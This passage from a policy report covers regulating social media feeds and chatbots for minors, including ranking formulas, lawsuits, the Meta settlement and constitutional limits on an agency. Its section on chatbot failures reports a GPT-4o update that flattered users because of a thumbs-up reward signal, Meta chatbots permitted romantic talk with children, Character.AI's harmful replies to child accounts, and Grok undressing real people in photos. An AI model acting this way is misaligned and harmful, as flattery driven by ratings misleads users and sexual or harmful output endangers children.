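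Protections for minors depend on knowing which users are minors. For years, platforms mostly just asked for a date of birth. Jurors in a 2026 trial in Los Angeles saw an internal Meta document estimating that about four million children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015, although the minimum age was 13. Companies now also estimate age from behaviour and ask users who dispute the estimate for a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI introduced age estimates for ChatGPT users in January 2026 and gives people the teenage version when the estimate is uncertain. This annoys some adults, but defaulting to the adult version would leave more children using it.

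Instagram's Teen Accounts, introduced in September 2024, make teenagers' accounts private, limit who can message them, and mute notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced a year later, let a parent set quiet hours and receive an alert when the system detects signs of acute distress, but only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

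Defaults matter far more than optional controls, because few families use the controls. According to *The Washington Post*, fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and only a small fraction of those teenagers' parents had changed any settings.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *The Wall Street Journal* published the point values in September 2021, from documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager who later called for a federal oversight body. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty. In simplified form, leaving out reshares and adjustments for how well people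 know each other, a post's score was:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(comment)

Each P is the predicted chance that this user will respond in that way. Suppose a photo of a garden has a 20 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a reaction and 0.5 percent of a comment. It scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45. A post blaming newcomers for ruining the town has chances of 5, 6 and 3 percent for the same responses, and scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.25. The angry post ranks far above the photo, even though the user is much less likely to "like" it.

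Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them toward attacks. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative. That is the party's own account, and parties have other reasons to go negative. Facebook's data are better evidence. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook had counted an angry reaction as several likes since 2017, and it took until September 2020 to cut that weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, according to documents reported by *The Washington Post*, and used Facebook just as much as before.

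Facebook staff found that the company's software was boosting posts it predicted would spread through long chains of reshares, and that removing the boost reduced the spread of false content. Facebook removed it for health and civic topics in the spring of 2020. When staff asked to go further, Zuckerberg didn't want to if it would reduce engagement, according to an internal note.

In 2020, academics working with Meta switched more than 23,000 Facebook users to a newest-first feed for three months. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* (2023) that these users spent much less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil language, but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. However, the experiment lasted only three months, during an election campaign, and could not undo years of earlier use or change what everyone else was posting.

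### The research on Instagram and teenagers

Haugen's documents also included Instagram's research on mental health, based on focus groups, diaries and surveys. In one presentation, staff reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Both figures rely on teenagers' own judgement of what caused their feelings, which nobody can judge very reliably.

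An experiment avoids that weakness, and Meta ran one in 2020 with the research firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project, and the public learned of it only in November 2025, from a brief by school districts suing the company. Meta said the method was flawed. That is plausible, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, but no one was in a better position than Meta to run an improved version.

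Outsiders have much less to work with. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, worked with academics and child-safety groups on *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). They set up teen and adult test accounts and tried to get around Instagram's safety tools as a curious teenager or a determined adult might. They tested 47 of the 53 tools they identified.

| Result | Tools | Share of those tested |
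|---|---|---|
| No longer available or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Helpful, but with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Effective | 8 | 17% |

Meta said the researchers had misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. Both sides could be partly right. Béjar and colleagues tested whether someone could defeat a tool, not how often that happens, so a tool that failed their test may still work in most cases. They also counted minor and major tools equally. But disagreements about method can't explain why some of the tools that Meta had advertised to parents no longer existed.

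### Four chatbot failures

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. On Sunday night OpenAI staff changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. This is close to what Critch and Russell had called deception two years earlier. Automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the favourable results. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason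 to block a launch.

OpenAI fixed the flattering ChatGPT update faster than any agency could have, but it had also released the update over its testers' doubts. Flattery this crude is also easy to notice. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide two weeks before the update, allege that months of conversations with an earlier version of GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Commercial pressure also continued. *The New York Times* reported that in October 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, its head of product told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

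Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages allowing romantic conversations with children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

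As a first, milder step, Character.AI, the companion app whose maker the Florida mother sued in 2024, announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers that December. The following year, adults working for two advocacy groups spent 50 hours talking to its characters from accounts registered to children, which gave them the version that was supposed to be safe. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The groups were looking for harmful interactions and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so an ordinary child's rate would probably be lower.

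In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. It was the strictest step any large companion chatbot company had taken, and it came a year after the lawsuit and 20 months after the boy's death. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the step may have been easier for it than it would be for Instagram. Its effectiveness depends on how well the company's age checks work.

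In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was altering photographs of real people to undress them. Any competent tester would have tried this before launch. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature to paying customers, and several days later said it would block such edits of real people. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general, including Illinois's, demanded that the company do more.

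### How well the case for self-policing holds up

The case for leaving this work to companies is serious. They can change a product overnight, whereas the FTC took almost four years to finish its study of social media and video streaming. They have the logs, the experiments and the engineers who built the system, and they can set limits on speech that the Constitution would probably stop a government from imposing. The White House accord rests on much the same reasoning.

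These companies mostly acted quickly when the failure was already public. OpenAI took days and Meta's chatbot staff took weeks to respond after outsiders had seen the problem. When only staff knew, corrections took years. The school districts' brief alleges that Instagram's researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default in 2019. Staff estimated that this would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages, but that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Instagram made new accounts private for users under 16 in 2021, and did so for all teenagers in 2024.

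Facebook's staff had the data and expertise to identify which weights in their ranking formula did damage, and OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off, but neither group had the authority to insist on a change. In Critch and Russell's story of the failed audit, employees complain first, but "it never seems to be a convenient time" to change a profitable strategy. The two researchers think such a company will rarely change course without some chance of exposure or outside intervention. Facebook's handling of the angry reaction is a partial counterexample, since the company cut the reaction's weight to zero a year before Haugen's documents came out, though only after years of argument among its staff.

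### The social media addiction trials

Lawsuits create that chance of exposure. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that a federal court in Oakland, California, has gathered thousands of cases against social media companies since 2022. State courts have many more. Judges pick a few test cases, known as bellwethers, to try first. The plaintiffs mostly attack design features such as endless scrolling, because Section 230 shields services from most liability for what their users post.

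A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on March 25, 2026, in a test case for similar lawsuits. The plaintiff, known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, by Huamani and Ortutay, reports that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They found that both companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent.

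Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The verdict doesn't really contradict that, since a substantial factor need not be the only cause. The jury decided one woman's case, so its verdict is weak evidence about the average user. The verdict also may not stand. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June, but *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that both companies are challenging it, and Meta filed its notice of appeal in July.

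The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million. The state had accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, post warnings, and restrict its chatbots. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

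The largest case went to trial in Oakland on August 18, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey became the first of 29 states to try their claims there. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on August 26, before a verdict and before Zuckerberg had to testify. It did not admit wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the federal deal the same day after pressing the lawyers on its details, Law360 reported in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

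These cases also exposed internal company documents. Jurors in Los Angeles saw one with milestones for daily time on Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that these were a check for senior managers, not goals for staff. Fear of such disclosures can also make a company more secretive. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers, and held that attorney-client privilege did not protect that advice.

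### What Meta agreed to change

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and can't use either between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers, offer them a feed that isn't personalised, and answer 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours. It must also ban the cosmetic surgery filters that Zuckerberg decided in 2020 to keep.

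An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems and staff, but not to legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general and publish summaries, and a court will enforce the terms. This is far more than the auditor in Critch and Russell's story had. But most of the obligations last ten years, and no audit is required in the last five.

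Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether its competitors accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, explains that Google and TikTok would each have to contribute about $5.3 billion and adopt similar time limits, night-time blocks and age checks. If they do, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour and its night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The clause suits Meta, which would otherwise lose teenagers to YouTube and TikTok every evening. It also makes sense as policy, because a teenager who hits the limit on one app can open another.

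Critics disagree about whether the deal goes too far or not far enough. New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that it was weaker than what his own state had won, although its two hours a day come to about 60 hours a month, compared with New Mexico's 90. The privacy group EPIC argues that many of the terms only make Meta deliver protections it already claimed to offer. Given what Béjar and colleagues found, that complaint is less damning than it sounds, because a court can enforce protections that Meta could otherwise quietly drop. *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that Meta will have to estimate the age of every user, including adults, and that attorneys general will be enforcing rules about content.

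### What damages can and cannot do

A damages award compensates the person who was hurt, which regulators seldom do well. After *AMG*, the FTC would struggle to get Kaley any money. But a jury that awards damages doesn't specify how to make the product safer, and the Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube without saying which features they should change.

Meta's $4.2 million share of Kaley's award is trivial for the company. The states' settlement would cost Meta at most $1.7 billion a year, which the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, equates to about ten days' profit. At that rate, Meta earns $4.2 million in a little over half an hour. Such awards become dangerous when there are many of them. The settlement doesn't end claims by individuals and school districts, and three thousand awards of the same size would cost Meta $12.6 billion, slightly more than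 the minimum it owes the states. The prospect of repeated awards gives a company good reason to change its product without being told how.

A company also has to wait years to learn what the law requires. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram in 2021, sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, when a child who was 12 at the start was an adult or nearly one. The Center for Digital Democracy points out that by then Meta had built AI into its whole advertising system. A regulator could have acted on evidence of likely harm without proving what caused one person's illness, and its rules would have applied to TikTok, YouTube and Dana's start-up from the same day.

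The states' settlement comes closer to regulation than any verdict, but every term required Meta's agreement. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers worry the states won concessions that would not survive a constitutional challenge if a law or court had imposed them. If those observers are right, a regulator could not simply copy the terms into a rule. A regulator would, however, have to publish a draft and hear objections, including from the adults whose ages Meta will now estimate.

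Damages law has its worst effect on research. If a company studies how its product harms people, future plaintiffs can use the findings as evidence, so the legally safest choice is not to do the study. CyberInsider reports that the settlement sets up an independent foundation to research teenage well-being, using data from people who agree to share it. That will help, but volunteers may differ from other teenagers, and only Meta has to supply the data. A regulator with the power to demand information could require every large platform to run a better-designed version of the week-long experiment that Meta abandoned, and to publish the results.

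## How constitutional and administrative law constrain a regulator

A federal agency that ordered Meta to repeat its week-long experiment, or to change how its feed ranks posts, could expect a lawsuit. Social media companies and their trade groups have already challenged many state laws in court. They could argue that a federal rule restricts speech, conflicts with Section 230, or exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency, or that officials skipped a required step. Other court rulings limit how far Congress can shield an agency's leaders from the president.

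### Feeds as speech

The First Amendment protects people who select and arrange other people's words, as well as those who write their own. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the majority applied the same principle to social media. Texas had forbidden large platforms to remove, label or demote posts because of their viewpoint. The justices sent the case back, along with a similar one from Florida, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they enforce their content standards in their main feeds, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of opinion.

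An algorithm agency therefore could not order a platform to show more conservative posts, or more liberal ones. It is much less clear whether it could restrict ranking by engagement. In a footnote, the majority declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. McBrien (2024), writing for the privacy group EPIC in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision as protecting little more than the enforcement of a platform's own guidelines. But the law professors Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, quoted in Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, put the number of algorithms that fit the footnote at "probably close to nil", since every platform moderates.

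The main test has been a 2024 California law that bars companies from giving a user they know to be under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Minors can still use search and see posts from accounts they have asked to follow. The trade group NetChoice sued first. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the group could not argue on its members' behalf that their algorithms are expressive, because each company's algorithm works differently and some may be more expressive than others. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately.

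In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the companies in the first round of their challenge to the California law. He divided each company's system into two stages. The first filters out posts that break the company's content rules. This filtering is expressive, and the law leaves it alone. The second ranks the remaining posts by predictions such as the chance of a like or a comment. The companies argued that the ranking conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the user's data, not the company, determine what "this" is. A feed full of cat videos, for example, does not reflect the company's view of cats.

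The companies also pointed out that their employees had chosen the goal. Davila held that a decision to maximise engagement is not a message either. This is the weakest part of the ruling. In 2018 Facebook weighted a comment as heavily as thirty likes because its leaders preferred conversation to passive viewing, which looks much like an editor's judgement. The law professor Jack Balkin argues more generally that algorithms maximise engagement because people programmed them to. Zhao answers that if "relevance" counts as a message, even a newest-first feed would qualify for protection. This answers TikTok well but is less persuasive against a company that openly favours some kinds of post.

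By Zhao's count, at least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's attempts to have their lawsuits dismissed early. At that stage judges must assume that the state's allegations are true, including Illinois's claim that TikTok's ranking ignores what is in the videos, but evidence at trial could show otherwise. Davila's ruling is also preliminary, though he later refused a second time to pause the law (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). In September the companies asked an appeals court to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

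### How strictly judges review a rule

If a rule restricts speech, whether courts uphold it depends largely on whether it singles out particular content. If it does, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and it usually fails. A content-neutral rule gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

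The Ninth Circuit applied both tests to the same California law. One provision stopped platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. The court treated this as a restriction based on content and held that it probably failed strict scrutiny, because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Another provision made minors' accounts private by default. Because it didn't depend on what anyone posted, it faced only intermediate scrutiny, which it survived. Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers in its settlement with the states, so the worry that the states won terms they could not have imposed by law is well founded for at least that term.

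Time limits are in doubt as well. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent agreed otherwise. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media* reports that she agreed the state has a compelling interest in protecting children but held that it could not impose a default limit on access to protected speech. Virginia is appealing, according to Nuechterlein. California also has a one-hour default, and Davila let the state enforce it. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because California's limit covers only the personalised feed and leaves the rest of the service open.

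Even a demand for information can raise a free speech problem. In 2024 Judge Davila blocked a requirement that companies publish each year how many minors use their services, and California did not appeal. An agency would face less legal risk if it collected such figures for its own use. In 1950 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's power to demand reports from companies.

### Chatbot replies

A chatbot generates its own text instead of arranging other people's posts, as a feed does. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit a Florida mother brought after her son's death. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss it, partly by arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025 she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she also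 allowed product liability claims over the app's design, rather than over the ideas in the chatbots' output.

The case settled in January 2026 before any appeals court reviewed her ruling, and the ruling does not bind other judges. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect text that people use a chatbot to create, but not to give the chatbot speech rights of its own. That seems plausible when a student uses a chatbot to draft an essay, but it is harder to apply to a companion app, where much of the text is the chatbot's side of a conversation.

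In Dana's case, an agency rule against training a companion on session length would regulate engineering. A requirement to check users' ages would too, although age checks can also burden adults' access to speech. A rule requiring the chatbot to drop its character and name a crisis line when a user mentions self-harm would dictate what it says, which gives the company a better argument against the rule. The agency might still win because the requirement is narrow and the harm is serious, but it would need evidence that the message helps.

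### Why a licence is the hardest power to defend

England censored printers through licensing until 1695, requiring official approval before publication. American courts have long been especially suspicious of prior restraints, which restrict speech before anyone can hear it. Unlike a fine, which punishes one statement after a trial, a licensing requirement lets officials keep a whole class of speech from the public without proving anything. People who need those officials' approval also tend to avoid offending them.

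The Supreme Court has not banned such schemes entirely. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a film censorship board must decide quickly, go to court itself if it wants to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. In later cases, the Court added that officials need definite standards. In drug approval, by contrast, the manufacturer carries the burden of proof, and the FDA's standard goal for a review is ten months. A law that copied this process for chatbots would face a serious constitutional challenge if courts treated the replies as speech.

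Supporters of licensing reply that safety rules govern conduct, because a licence for a frontier model would depend on whether the model can help someone break into a power grid, not on the views expressed in its output. Mark and Scher, who favour requiring approval, think courts would probably accept the requirement even if the First Amendment applies, provided the procedure has safeguards like those in *Freedman*. Past litigation over software offers limited guidance. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. He won in the trial court and before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, but the government relaxed its rules and the case ended without a binding precedent.

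The conduct argument works best where officials can measure a dangerous ability without judging the worth of a model's output. An agency that refused a licence because an AI companion was "manipulative" or "unhealthy" would need to define those terms much more exactly.

### Section 230 and recommendations

Section 230 prohibits treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The law has exceptions, including one for federal criminal law, but it can block civil claims by government agencies as well as private people.

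Courts disagree about whether Section 230 also covers a platform's decision to recommend a post. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died in 2021 after TikTok's feed showed her videos of people choking themselves until they passed out. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit reasoned from *Moody* that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, it is not information that someone else provided, and Section 230 does not protect it. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in February 2025, in a lawsuit alleging that Facebook's algorithm radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. A family in Philadelphia can therefore bring a claim in federal court that would be barred for a family in Baltimore. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case on other grounds.

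The companies' two defences are hard to reconcile, because they describe the feed as their own expression under the First Amendment and as a way of publishing other people's expression under Section 230. Their opponents have a similar difficulty. Davila's view that a personalised feed expresses nothing helps California, but it removes the Third Circuit's reason for denying TikTok protection under Section 230.

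Many plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by attacking a product's design. In June 2026 the Los Angeles trial judge rejected Meta's and Google's Section 230 defence because the verdict for Kaley rested on design features, not content. In August the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The ruling let some 2,400 cases go ahead without a decision on whether the defence applies (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Chatbot companies have less to gain from Section 230 because their own product generates the reply. Character Technologies did not rely on it when asking Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* case.

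Section 230 is mainly a drafting problem for a new regulator because Congress can amend the statute. A bill creating an agency could state that Section 230 is no defence against the agency's rules.

### How clearly Congress has to write

For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

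*Loper Bright* affected technology policy within months. The Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly reversed its position on whether a 1996 law let it require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* to hold that the law did not, and struck down the commission's latest rule. An algorithm agency with a mandate to prevent "harmful design" would face the same risk each time it applied those words to something new.

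The stricter major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance, as the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The FDA's experience with tobacco shows how the need for authorisation can delay regulation. In 1996 the agency claimed authority over cigarettes under its general power to regulate drugs and devices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not meant to give it that authority, and Congress did not grant it until 2009. Mark and Scher conclude that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval of AI models.

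Both doctrines push Congress to write detailed statutes, which quickly become outdated as technology changes. Suppose a statute banned ranking posts for minors "by predicted engagement". YouTube told Davila that its system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction", and it would presumably tell the agency the same thing to argue that the ban didn't apply. California avoided this problem by regulating the information a feed uses instead of the feed's purpose. But its definition covers only posts "generated or shared by users", so it probably doesn't cover companion chatbots.

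Congress can also expressly authorize the agency to define a term or set "reasonable" limits. The majority in *Loper Bright* accepted that judges should respect such a grant of discretion, as long as the agency stays within it. A workable statute would name feeds and companion chatbots, list the agency's powers, and leave the technical definitions to agency rules.

### Commissioners the president can dismiss

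Congress has traditionally protected regulators from the White House by barring the president from dismissing their members without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to give FTC commissioners this protection. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion treats the FTC's rulemaking, in-house decisions and lawsuits as executive power, so the people who exercise it must answer to the president. The opinion leaves more room for bodies that only investigate and inform, so members of a commission that studied algorithms and published its findings might still be protected.

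The ruling does not prevent Congress from creating a multi-member commission or from capping the seats one party may hold. But the FTC has had such a cap since 1914, and the cap did not stop President Trump from dismissing both Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

If Congress still wrote protection from dismissal into a new bill, a court would probably strike out that clause and leave the rest. The commission would then lose its independence but keep its broad powers, even if supporters had agreed to those powers only because it would be independent. Taking the powers back could require a two-thirds majority in both chambers, because a president would probably veto the attempt. Justice Gorsuch made this point in his concurrence, which the Congressional Research Service discusses.

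Supermajority voting rules can restore some bipartisanship, but they also let a president stop a commission from issuing rules by removing members. If a commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to issue a rule, the minority's two members can block any rule by voting together. But if a president who dislikes regulation dismisses both and leaves their seats empty, the commission can't issue rules. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes for most important decisions, lost the ability to make them in spring 2025 after a dismissal and several departures.

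### How long a rule takes

Most federal agencies use the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which is simpler than the FTC's. An agency still has to answer significant comments and explain its final rule, which it normally publishes at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House also reviews important drafts. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection or failed to explain its choice, so staff spend much of their time building a record to defend the rule in court.

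In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Rules can be late even when Congress sets a deadline. In 2008, Congress gave the vehicle safety regulator three years to set a standard for rear visibility. The regulator didn't issue the rule, which requires rear-view cameras, until 2014, and it didn't apply to all new cars until 2018.

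ChatGPT appeared only about four years before December 2026. Mark and Scher think the mismatch between the pace of AI development and the pace of federal rulemaking could be a greater obstacle to approval of AI models than the First Amendment. Congress could reduce it by allowing temporary rules that take effect immediately and expire unless the agency completes the full procedure. Agencies can already skip advance public comment for "good cause", but judges read that exception narrowly.

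### A ranking rule for minors, tested

Suppose Congress creates an agency that proposes a rule barring platforms from using a minor's past behaviour to rank posts unless a parent agrees. The rule would leave search, followed accounts and the platform's content standards unchanged. The girl in the earlier example, whose feed had become almost entirely dieting posts, would instead see recent posts from accounts she had chosen.

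Under Davila's reasoning, the rule doesn't restrict speech, so the free speech challenge fails. If an appeals court disagrees, the agency should expect at least intermediate scrutiny and will have to show that the rule is likely to help. The 2020 experiment with newest-first feeds on Facebook is the obvious evidence, but its results were mixed, and it did not study teenagers' health. A careful agency would first use its power over information to order a trial with teenagers.

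A narrower rule that barred platforms from recommending dieting posts to girls who linger on them would invite strict scrutiny because it singles out a subject, even though it would target the harm directly and leave cooking videos unaffected. Free speech law therefore favours the blunter version, which takes personalised recommendations away from every minor whose parents don't opt in, including those who benefit from them.

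A platform might next argue that ranking is part of publishing, so Section 230 blocks the rule. One sentence in the statute would answer that argument. The agency's authority also depends on the statute. If it names personalised ranking for minors, there is little basis for a challenge under *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine. If it gives the agency only a general mandate against unfair practices, a rule that changes the main product of several of the world's largest companies could well be struck down, as the FDA's tobacco rule was.

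*Slaughter* would affect how long the commission enforced the rule, but not the rule's validity. A new president could replace the commissioners on the first day. The new commissioners would need notice and comment to repeal the rule, but they could stop bringing cases without it.

Delay might do more damage than any of these. California's governor signed its feed law in September 2024, and the companies were still fighting it two years later. If the federal rule took the average four years and a court then suspended it for two more, a girl who was 12 when the statute passed would be 18 and too old to be covered by the time the rule took effect.

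### What Congress can change

Congress can create a regulator despite these obstacles. The bill that creates it could also amend Section 230 and the rulemaking procedure, since both are ordinary statutes, and clear drafting would solve most of the problem of agency power. Congress cannot override the First Amendment or *Slaughter* by statute. *Slaughter* rules out a particular kind of leadership. The First Amendment rules out orders about viewpoint, and very probably a licence that lets officials judge posts or replies by what they say. It allows confidential reporting, inspections, audits and many rules about defaults. It may also allow limits on personalised ranking, depending on how higher courts answer the question in the *Moody* footnote. An agency with those powers could require much of what Meta accepted in its settlement, though probably not the hidden like counts.

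## Why Congress has not created an agency

Congress could create a regulator for interactive algorithms despite the legal obstacles, but it has not done so for political reasons. In the 1990s, leaders of both parties decided that internet companies should largely regulate themselves. Members who have since wanted to change that policy have faced Senate voting rules, rival committees, lobbying and a long dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws.

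### The choices of the 1990s

Congress used to have its own technology experts. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, had about 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million, and wrote long studies for committees on subjects such as acid rain and computer security. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and closed the office the next year by ending its funding. The closure probably left members more dependent on companies to explain how their feeds work. But the office had no power to regulate, and ignorance does not explain Congress's recent inaction well. Congress learned from Frances Haugen's documents in 2021 what Facebook's ranking formula rewarded, and still passed no law on ranking.

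A White House decision mattered more. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its policy for business on the internet. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple" legal environment. The administration reasoned that the technology was changing too fast for detailed rules, and that rules designed for telephones and broadcasting could do damage if applied to the web. This was a sensible view at the time, because most websites showed every visitor the same pages.

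In 2000 the FTC tested the policy by surveying commercial websites that collected personal information. Only a fifth of the sites in its random sample even partly followed all four basic practices: telling visitors about the collection, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law. A new chairman dropped the request the following year, and Congress did not pass such a law.

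When Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, no agency was responsible for overseeing it. Anyone who wanted one had to persuade Congress to reverse a hands-off policy that seemed to have worked very well for American companies. That attitude was still common in 2023, when Dick Durbin, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that many senators had built careers on the belief that the economy thrives when government stays out of it (Roll Call, *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*, 2023).

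### Sixty votes and the House calendar

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, and would almost certainly exclude a provision giving a new agency power over feeds.

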